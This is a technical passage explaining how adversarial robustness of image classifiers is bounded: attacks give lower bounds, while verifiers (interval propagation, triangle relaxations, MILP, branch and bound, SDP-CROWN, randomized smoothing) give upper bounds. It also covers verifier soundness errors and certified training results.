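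Measurements by Croce and colleagues show that accuracy under attack is only a partial guide to accuracy on damaged pictures. On CIFAR-10 pictures with simulated noise, blur, weather and similar damage, an ordinary network has an average accuracy of 73.46%, while an adversarially trained network with 66.56% accuracy under attack reaches 82.82%. But in an example included with their software, which tests four networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy fog, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly and the three adversarially trained ones only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

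Robustness to one kind of attack also doesn't always carry over to others. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks in 2023 against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When they scored each network by its worst result, accuracy was below random guessing. AutoAttack doesn't measure this weakness, because each run covers a single threat model.

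## How certificates bound robust error from above

An attack tries a limited number of pictures, whereas a verifier covers every picture in the ball at once. The verifier computes a number $\underline{m}$ that the margin cannot fall below:

$$\underline{m} \;\le\; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m(x', y)$$

If $\underline{m}$ is positive, every permitted picture gets the right answer, and the calculation is a certificate. Otherwise the picture may be vulnerable, or the bound may simply be too low. (In practice, a verifier bounds the correct score minus each wrong score separately, and all of these bounds have to be positive.)

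As Tjeng and colleagues explain, an incomplete verifier works with a larger set of outputs than the network can produce, so it leaves some safe pictures without a certificate. A complete verifier works with the exact set of possible outputs and, given enough time, returns a certificate or an adversarial example for every picture. If it runs out of time on a picture, that picture has no certificate and counts towards the certified error.

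### Intervals on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, each of which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units with inputs $z_1, z_2$ and outputs $v_1, v_2$:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad v_i = \max(0, z_i), \qquad m = 2.5 - v_1 - v_2$$

If both units are active, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, its output is also at most 2. The lowest margin in the box is therefore 0.5, so the network is safe.

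Interval propagation, the simplest way to look for a proof, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each unit through the network. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

| Quantity | Interval propagation | True range |
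|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $m$ | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Every range is exact until the last step. The value −1.5 requires both units to output 2 at the same input, but $v_1 = 2$ only at $(1, 1)$ and $v_2 = 2$ only at $(1, -1)$. Interval propagation keeps the range of each unit but not which inputs produce which values. The first layer's ranges are still exact under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, because the entries of the picture vary independently. In a deep network, each later layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

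### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a verifier knows that a unit's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU passes $z$ on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it always outputs zero. In both cases the unit is stable and behaves like a straight line. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit is undecided, and its graph has a bend at zero. The triangle relaxation replaces this bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

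$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

These conditions are linear, so a standard linear program can find the lowest margin that they allow. In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, and the upper side of each triangle is $v_i \le (z_i + 2)/2$. This gives

$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - \frac{z_1 + 2}{2} - \frac{z_2 + 2}{2} \;=\; 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5$$

The bound improves from −1.5 to −0.5 because the calculation keeps the inputs as variables and $x_2$ cancels, but it still isn't a proof. At the input $(1, 0)$, both units output 1, but the triangles allow 1.5 for each. The triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where the true output is zero but the triangle allows outputs up to $-ul/(u-l)$. Wide ranges therefore make loose triangles, which produce wider ranges in the next layer.

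A large network would need a separate linear program for the range of every unit, perhaps millions in all, so most fast verifiers use linear bound propagation instead, as in the calculation above. They choose one line above each undecided unit and one line below it, then substitute backwards through the layers until the margin has a lower bound of the form $g \cdot x' + c$. Over a box, this function reaches its minimum at a corner determined by the signs of $g$. The lower line can be $v \ge \alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a verifier called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the values of $\alpha$ that give the highest bound. Every such $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early only makes the bound less tight.

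### Exact encoding

The triangle can be made exact with one extra variable per undecided unit. Let $a$ be 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, and require

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le u\,a, \qquad v \le z - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

The second and fourth conditions force $v = z$ when $a = 1$, and the first and third force $v = 0$ when $a = 0$. The search for a negative margin is now a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for these. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions reduce to the triangle again.

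Stable units need no extra variable, so narrow ranges save much work. Tjeng and colleagues first compute each range with intervals and use the slower linear programs only for units that remain undecided. On one digit classifier at $\epsilon = 0.1$, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per picture, and for at least half of the pictures the solver didn't have to search. When they computed the ranges over every valid picture instead of only those in the ball, the average time rose to 58 seconds, and the average number of subproblems examined rose from about 2 to 650.

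### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the fast relaxation with the exact search. It computes a bound, and if the bound isn't positive, it splits an undecided unit into an active case and an inactive case, then bounds each separately. The split unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

On the example network, we split the first unit:

1. **First unit inactive.** Now $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 \le 2$, so the margin is at least 0.5. This case is proved.
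2. **First unit active.** Now $v_1 = x_1 + x_2$. With the triangle for the second unit, the bound is $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which falls to −0.5 at $(1, 1)$. We have to split the second unit as well.
   - If the second unit is inactive, $m = 2.5 - x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.5.
   - If it is active, $m = 2.5 - 2x_1$, which is also at least 0.5.

The three final cases cover the whole box, so the picture has a certificate. If the constant in the margin were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the last case would produce a counterexample, because the margin at $(1, 0)$ would be −0.5.

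With $k$ undecided units, a verifier may face up to $2^k$ cases. The method is practical only because a good bound settles many of them together, as it did in the first case above. A verifier can also split the box of inputs into smaller boxes, which narrows every range. This works well when there are few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, which can process tens of thousands of such pieces at once on a graphics processor.

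### Why relaxations stay loose

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to improve the bound before any split. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found a limit on many of these attempts. They considered every method that replaces each unit, separately, with a convex region containing its graph. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) For a ReLU with a known range, the triangle is the smallest such region, so no method in this family can do better than triangles with the best possible ranges. In the example network the ranges are already exact, and the best bound these methods can give is −0.5.

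Other verifiers use the dual problem. They allow the network's equations to be violated, penalize each violation, and search for the penalties that give the highest lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU and many other units, the best penalties give the same bound as the triangle relaxation, so these verifiers cannot improve on it.

They then measured how close existing methods came to the best bound the relaxation allows, which took more than 22 years of processor time. Solving the relaxation exactly gave bounds only slightly better than those of a fast method by Wong and Kolter, and most of the gap between the bounds and the attack results remained. A faster or more accurate way of solving the same relaxation would therefore not have narrowed the gap much.

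The limit doesn't apply to methods that consider several units together. In the example, every input satisfies

$$v_1 + v_2 \;\le\; x_1 + 1$$

whereas adding the upper sides of the two triangles gives only $v_1 + v_2 \le x_1 + 2$. With the new inequality, the margin is at least $1.5 - x_1$, so it never falls below 0.5 and the network is certified without any splitting. Such an inequality is a cutting plane, because it cuts away combinations of outputs that the triangles allow and the network can't produce. The verifiers GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cutting planes to branch and bound. A network has far too many possible cuts to include them all, so the difficulty is finding useful ones.

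### Round balls and SDP-CROWN

Linear bound propagation has another source of error for $\ell_2$ budgets. It chooses its lines for a box, so it first encloses the $\ell_2$ ball in one. The box's corners are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where $n$ is the number of entries in the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.

Semidefinite programming can represent the coupling between units that a round ball creates, but its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, so it becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 units. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of semidefinite programs to derive a better constant term for the linear bounds, adding one parameter per layer.

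A small case shows the effect. Let the margin be $1.5 - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$ on a disc of radius 1. Lines chosen for the enclosing square give

$$m \;\ge\; 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2),$$

which falls to −0.21 on the disc. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and raises the constant from 0.5 to 0.79. The minimum becomes 0.09, which is the true lowest margin.

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures and a network with 65,000 units, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 8/255. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the pictures, and adding branch and bound and cutting planes raised this only to 6%. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, in an average of 73 seconds per picture. Even a crude method that bounds how fast the margin can fall by multiplying the layers' spectral norms certified 47.5%, so ordinary bound propagation did very poorly here.

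The result covers only networks that Chiu and colleagues had trained to have small spectral norms, and a budget about a sixteenth of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. On a small digit classifier, SDP-CROWN certified only 32.5%, compared with 41% for GCP-CROWN and 53% for a full semidefinite program, which took about 18 minutes per picture. The improvement also applies only to $\ell_2$ budgets, because the ball for the more common $\ell_\infty$ budgets is already a box.

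### What NP-completeness implies

By the construction of Katz and colleagues described earlier, exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but this doesn't limit how quickly a verifier can check a particular trained network. A polynomial-time method for every network also remains possible, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ.

The verification competition VNN-COMP uses the same construction as a test. Its SAT ReLU benchmark, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), converts 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, with between 2 and 100 variables, into networks with one hidden layer. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and three of the seven tools gave the right answer for all 100. This shows that NP-completeness is no reason to expect a verifier to fail, though it doesn't make the general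 problem any easier, because puzzles of this size are easy for programs designed to solve them.

An adversarial example is easy to check, but a proof that none exists may consist of thousands of cases. Verifiers usually report only that they found a proof, and Kaulen and colleagues would like a future competition to require the proofs themselves.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a set of permitted inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. α,β-CROWN won in 2025. The table shows its results on five benchmarks.

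| Benchmark | Network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 units, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million weights | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 weights | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million weights | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

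Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first verified these networks, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of under two minutes per case.

The other rows don't give certified accuracies, because the researchers who proposed each benchmark selected the cases. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmarks for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformer, and removed pictures that a basic verifier could certify. For the transformer, they also removed pictures on which a long PGD attack succeeded, and the budget was only 1/255. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has by far the most weights, but some of its cases let the attacker change only a single pixel, which leaves most units stable. The much smaller transformer still had 75 undecided cases. Training also matters a lot,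 because certified training is designed to keep a network's bounds tight.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 and Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

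### A certificate for a different classifier

Exact verifiers and relaxations both need access to every layer of the network. Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture that Mustafa and colleagues used for their generalization bounds, needs only the network's answers. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the correct class has probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, no change to the picture with $\ell_2$ length below

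$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area.

The formula comes from the worst network consistent with $p$, which has a flat boundary between the pictures it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. For a share $p$ of the noisy copies to land on the correct side, the original picture must be exactly $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the boundary. An attacker has to move the picture that far before half of its noisy copies are misclassified, and no other network with the same $p$ reaches that point after a smaller move.

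With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 90\%$, the radius is 0.32. To cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the network has to answer correctly on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it makes the pictures harder to recognize. The method suits $\ell_2$ budgets best, because covering the $\ell_\infty$ box of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, the distance to its corners.

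Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so a tester estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the right answer, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 10,000 certificates, at most ten would be false on average.

A certificate of this kind covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may still misclassify a picture much closer than $r$ to the certified one, because the certificate only requires it to classify most noisy copies of the certified picture correctly. The smoothed classifier's certified error therefore can't serve as an upper bound to compare with AutoAttack's result on the original network. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network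 many times per picture.

### Errors in verifiers

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. One false proof makes the certified error too low, and enough of them can bring it below the robust error.

For VNN-COMP 2025, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark called SoundnessBench to catch such mistakes. Every case in it has a hidden counterexample that PGD is unlikely to find, so any claimed proof must be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and wrongly reported proofs for 12 cases. CORA found none and wrongly reported proofs for 18. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a known counterexample. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that offers only probabilistic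 guarantees.

These errors were found because the designers knew the answers or because another tool gave a different result. Neither check is available when every attack on a picture fails and only one verifier reports a proof.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks with rounding

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. In single precision, the next number after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24} + 2$, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ has no effect. Evaluated from left to right, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is therefore 0, whereas $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1.

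Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. They added a hidden switch to a digit classifier, a unit that adds fixed numbers whose sum depends on how the computer rounds. One switch adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts it. From left to right, the sum is 512. If the computer adds the large number first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0, which turns the switch on and makes the network give wrong answers. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test pictures with the switch off and 0.11% with it on.

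They tested three switches that react to the order in which numbers are added, using all eight combinations of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They then ran ten configurations of eight well-known verifiers on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed only if it certified none of those images.

| Switch | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
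|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

A further switch reacted to whether the network ran in single or double precision. It worked as designed, and all ten set-ups missed it.

Some of these verifiers handle rounding carefully, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact real-number result. Order 1 was easy to catch because the verifiers' rounding errors happened to cover the dangerous value. Szász and colleagues argue that the four set-ups that caught Order 2 also did so by luck, since nothing in their design guarantees it.

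The third switch was never triggered in the environments tested, so it is the weakest evidence of a practical danger, though Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order of operations a complex system might use. The precision switch doesn't have this weakness. A more important limitation is that somebody has to plant a switch. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so it mainly threatens certificates whose margin is barely above zero. A buyer has more reason to worry about a network from an untrusted supplier.

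If the deployed system always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and interval propagation then bounds the result the computer actually produces. Szász and colleagues offer no solution for systems whose order varies from run to run, and they suspect that finding the worst order is itself NP-hard.

Rounding affects adversarial examples too. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organizers found counterexamples that violated the output condition on one machine and satisfied it on another. Earlier competitions had allowed a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted set. If it violates the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the reference machine, the tool still gets its points, but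 the organizers no longer treat the counterexample as evidence that another tool's proof is wrong.

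## How far apart the lower and upper bounds are

The distance between a network's attack error $E_A$ and its certified error $C$ has two parts, one on each side of the robust error $R$:

$$C - E_A = (R - E_A) + (C - R)$$

The gap between the two bounds consists of undecided pictures, which have neither a known adversarial example nor a proof of robustness. Some are vulnerable pictures that the attack missed (the search gap), and the rest are safe pictures that the verifier could not certify (the proof gap). Separating the two groups requires an exact answer for each undecided picture, which researchers have obtained mostly for small networks.

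### Networks with exact answers

Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier that returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists for each picture it settles within 20 minutes, so it gives both a lower and an upper bound on robust error. The table compares these bounds with PGD's attack error and with earlier certificates. All budgets are $\ell_\infty$, and "certified" means that the training method was designed to achieve a low certified error.

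| Network and training | $\epsilon$ | No attack | PGD | New lower bound | New upper bound | Earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Same design, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Same design, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Same design, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
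| Same design, PGD training | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | – |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 4.45% |
| Same design, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 41.98% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, PGD training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 34.77% |
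| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 78.52% |

In five rows the new lower and upper bounds are equal, so we know the robust error exactly and can split the older gap into vulnerable pictures that PGD missed and safe pictures that the earlier certificates failed to cover. In the first four rows, each budget has its own network. As the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.4, PGD missed 27, 114, 309 and 976 vulnerable pictures out of 10,000, while the certificates failed to cover 144, 682, 924 and 1,351 safe ones. The certificates' shortfall was larger at every budget, but PGD's grew by a factor of about 36, compared with about 9 for the certificates.

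PGD missed a larger share of the vulnerable pictures than these error rates suggest, because attack error also counts pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the network misclassified 2,613 unaltered pictures. Another 2,285 were vulnerable, and PGD missed 43% of those. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, it missed 11% of the vulnerable pictures. AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, would probably have missed fewer.

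Most of the misses were pictures whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues grouped pictures by the exact distance to that example and ran PGD once on each, from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, and its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached $\epsilon$. Their explanation is that PGD climbs to a maximum near its starting point, so it succeeds only if it starts in a region that leads up to an adversarial example. If the nearest example is barely inside the ball, that region is probably small. They point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have most of its adversarial examples just inside the ball.

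Four of the five networks with exact answers had certified training, which makes proofs easier, so they are not a fair sample of all networks. The small convolutional network trained with PGD has the same design as the first one in the table, with 4,804 ReLUs. On average, 546 of them were undecided per picture, compared with 121 in the certified network, and the verifier took 136 seconds per picture instead of 3.5. The PGD-trained network's robust error could be between 4.21% and 7.21%.

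### How close attacks come to the nearest adversarial example

Another way to test an attack is to compare the distance of the adversarial example it finds with the smallest possible distance. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a tiny digit classifier with three layers of 24 units. For each of ten pictures, they tried to make the classifier output each of the nine other digits. The Carlini–Wagner attack found an initial adversarial example in all 90 cases. The exact verifier Reluplex then searched for a closer one, repeatedly halving the range of possible smallest distances until it was narrower than 0.001.

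Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases for the $\ell_\infty$ distance. In those, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The true minimum was smaller by about 12% per case on average. For a second network, trained on PGD's adversarial examples, Reluplex finished 81 cases and the average difference was again about 12%. A gap of this size can make a tester with a fixed budget of 0.04 wrongly count a picture as robust, because the nearest adversarial example may be at 0.038 while the attack stops at 0.042.

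The attack did much worse than its average in many cases, where the true minimum was 30% or 40% below its result. For one picture of a 9, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target digit. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a poor local minimum. When they first took a small step towards the true nearest adversarial example, the same descent reached it. Small random steps hardly helped, so restarts would not have fixed the problem.

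The exact distances also show that adversarial training moved the adversarial examples further away. An attack alone could not show this, because training might only have kept the attack from finding the nearby ones. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the average true minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose by nearly the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18.

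These results come from very small networks and only from cases that were easy enough for Reluplex to finish. Reluplex ran out of time on the other 52 cases for the ordinary network, so their true minimums are unknown.

Certificates did much worse on a similar test. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact minimum distances for 100 images on small digit classifiers trained in the ordinary way, then compared them with the largest distances that earlier verifiers could certify. Under $\ell_\infty$, the best certified distance was less than half the true minimum.

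### Undecided pictures in larger networks

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, measured how many of the first 100 test pictures current tools leave undecided for each of seven networks. The table gives the share that the network classifies correctly, the share that survives attack, and the share that α,β-CROWN proves safe with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The last two columns give the share still undecided after α,β-CROWN and after their own verifier, Hybrid MILP.

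| Network | $\epsilon$ | Correct | Survive attack | Proved | Undecided | Undecided, Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 99% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 13% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 99% | 96% | 50% | 46% | 8% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 97% | 86% | 28% | 58% | 15% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 97% | 91% | 37% | 54% | 8% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 0.035 | 100% | 94% | 44% | 50% | 10% |
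| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 2/255 | 78% | 62% | 42% | 20% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for certificates | 8/255 | 29% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the pictures are undecided for the first network, although it has only 500 ReLUs. The last network has 107,496 ReLUs, but no pictures are undecided because its training made it easy to verify. However, it classifies only 29% of unchanged pictures correctly.

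More time helps little on the hard networks. The number of cases a verifier can check grows only in proportion to its running time, but each undecided ReLU can double the number it needs to check. On the first network, raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 10 seconds to 2,000 increased the share of proved pictures from 33% to 40%. Three other verifiers had up to 10,000 seconds per picture, and the best of them proved 49%.

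Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN briefly, then computes the range of each unit with a small mixed-integer program that treats only the most important ReLUs exactly. On the first network, it proved 77 of the 100 pictures safe in an average of 46 seconds each. At least 37 of the 50 undecided pictures were therefore safe, so the attack can have missed at most 13 unsafe ones. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it proved nine of the 20 undecided pictures safe, which narrowed the range for robust accuracy from 42–62% to 51–62%. The other 11 remain undecided.

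Results like these suggest that for networks without certified training, most of the gap is usually a proof gap. SDP-CROWN gave similar evidence for $\ell_2$ changes. It certified 63.5% of pictures on a network where verifiers based on bound propagation certified at most 6%, so safe pictures made up at least 57.5 percentage points of the gap those verifiers left. But a better verifier shows only that the pictures it certifies are safe. The rest may be undecided because they are vulnerable, so we can't assume they are safe too.

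The interval also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues repeated their exact calculation for the first network in their table with two free solvers instead of the commercial one. The network's robust error is 4.38%, but one free solver gave bounds of 4.30% and 4.82%, and the other gave 3.50% and 7.30%. The lower bound fell as well because this verifier uses the same search to find adversarial examples and to prove robustness.

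Certificates from different verifiers can be combined, just as attacks can. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, an earlier verifier had certified 372 images on which Tjeng and colleagues' verifier ran out of time. Accepting a proof from either verifier lowers the certified error from 30.81% to 27.09%.

Small changes to a network can also make it much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in that network's first layer to zero, along with 25% of those in the second, and rescaled the rest. Its ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The upper bound dropped from 30.81% to 18.26%, and the lower bound rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%. Proofs about the sparser network don't apply to the original, but the comparison makes it likely that most of the original's undecided pictures were safe.

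Verifiers are still improving. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) try both states of each undecided ReLU and record which other ReLUs each state forces on or off. With this information, two existing verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, can discard impossible combinations early, and they proved up to 34% more cases.

### Training a network for certificates

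Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training lowers an upper bound instead. Suppose a verifier shows that the correct score exceeds the score of class $j$ by at least $\underline{m}_j$ everywhere in the ball. The worst cross-entropy loss is then at most

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

and training can adjust the weights to reduce this quantity.

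The verifier runs at every training step, so it has to be fast, and the standard choice is the crudest method, interval propagation. It also gives better results than most tighter methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that training with linear relaxations kept the weights small, and they suspect that this restricts the network too much at large budgets. Interval training often fails because its bounds are so loose at the start. The paper's method, CROWN-IBP, combines interval bounds with a tighter linear bound on the margin.

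A network trained this way adapts to the method that produced its bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with interval propagation at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and then verified it with three methods. Interval propagation gave a certified error of 10.68%. CROWN, a linear method that is usually tighter, gave 65.26%, and an older linear relaxation gave 97.77%. The 10.68% is still a valid upper bound on robust error, because a sound proof holds even if other methods fail to find it. Training against PGD can similarly produce a network that does well only against PGD, but then a low attack error may understate the robust error.

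Recent methods mix the two kinds of training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a "teacher" network on PGD's adversarial examples. They then train a "student" of the same design with the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{teacher on } x \,\|\, \text{student on } x_{\text{adv}}\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{interval}},$$

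where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an adversarial picture computed against the student and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the upper bound above, computed with intervals. The first term asks the student to respond to the attacked picture as the teacher responds to the unchanged one. The table gives accuracies for each pair.

| Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
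| MNIST, 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0 |
| | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
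| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The evidence that the teachers' certified accuracy is "about 0" is thin. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten pictures for each teacher, with 1,000 seconds per picture, and it certified none of them. Even if it could certify a quarter of all pictures, it would fail on all ten in a random sample about 6% of the time. The teachers are clearly hard to verify, but their certified accuracy could be well above zero.

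For the students, AutoAttack and the certificates are never more than 3.4 points apart, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they are 0.85 points apart. Certified training has nearly closed the gap there, but the student is almost 20 points less accurate than the teacher on unchanged pictures, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who mostly classifies ordinary pictures. The student is also 5.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is at least 35.84%, and the teacher's is at most 41.99%, so the teacher may well be more robust.

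It looks worse beside larger networks. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones at the same budget, have 82–94% accuracy on unchanged pictures and 27–64% under AutoAttack. Part of that advantage comes from bigger designs, so comparing a teacher and a student of the same design is a fairer way to measure how much certification lowers accuracy.

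Progress at this budget has been slow. In 2019, CROWN-IBP had a certified accuracy of 33.06%, 2.8 points below the 2026 student's. Melis and colleagues list one network that does better than both, SortNet, with 40.39%. It replaces the usual layers with distance calculations that limit how fast the output can change. Progress has been much faster at smaller budgets. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 53.97% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the 2026 student certifies 65.08%.

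On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the student's certified accuracy is 93.98%, while its teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.83%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. So if the verifier is sound, the student is more robust than its teacher on this test set, and no better attack could reverse the order.

Usually the intervals overlap, so they don't determine which network is more robust. Melis and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a rival method, CC-DIST, under the same conditions at 2/255. It had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified accuracy, while their own method gave 68.38% and 65.20%. CC-DIST would rank first on a leaderboard based on AutoAttack but second on one based on certificates.

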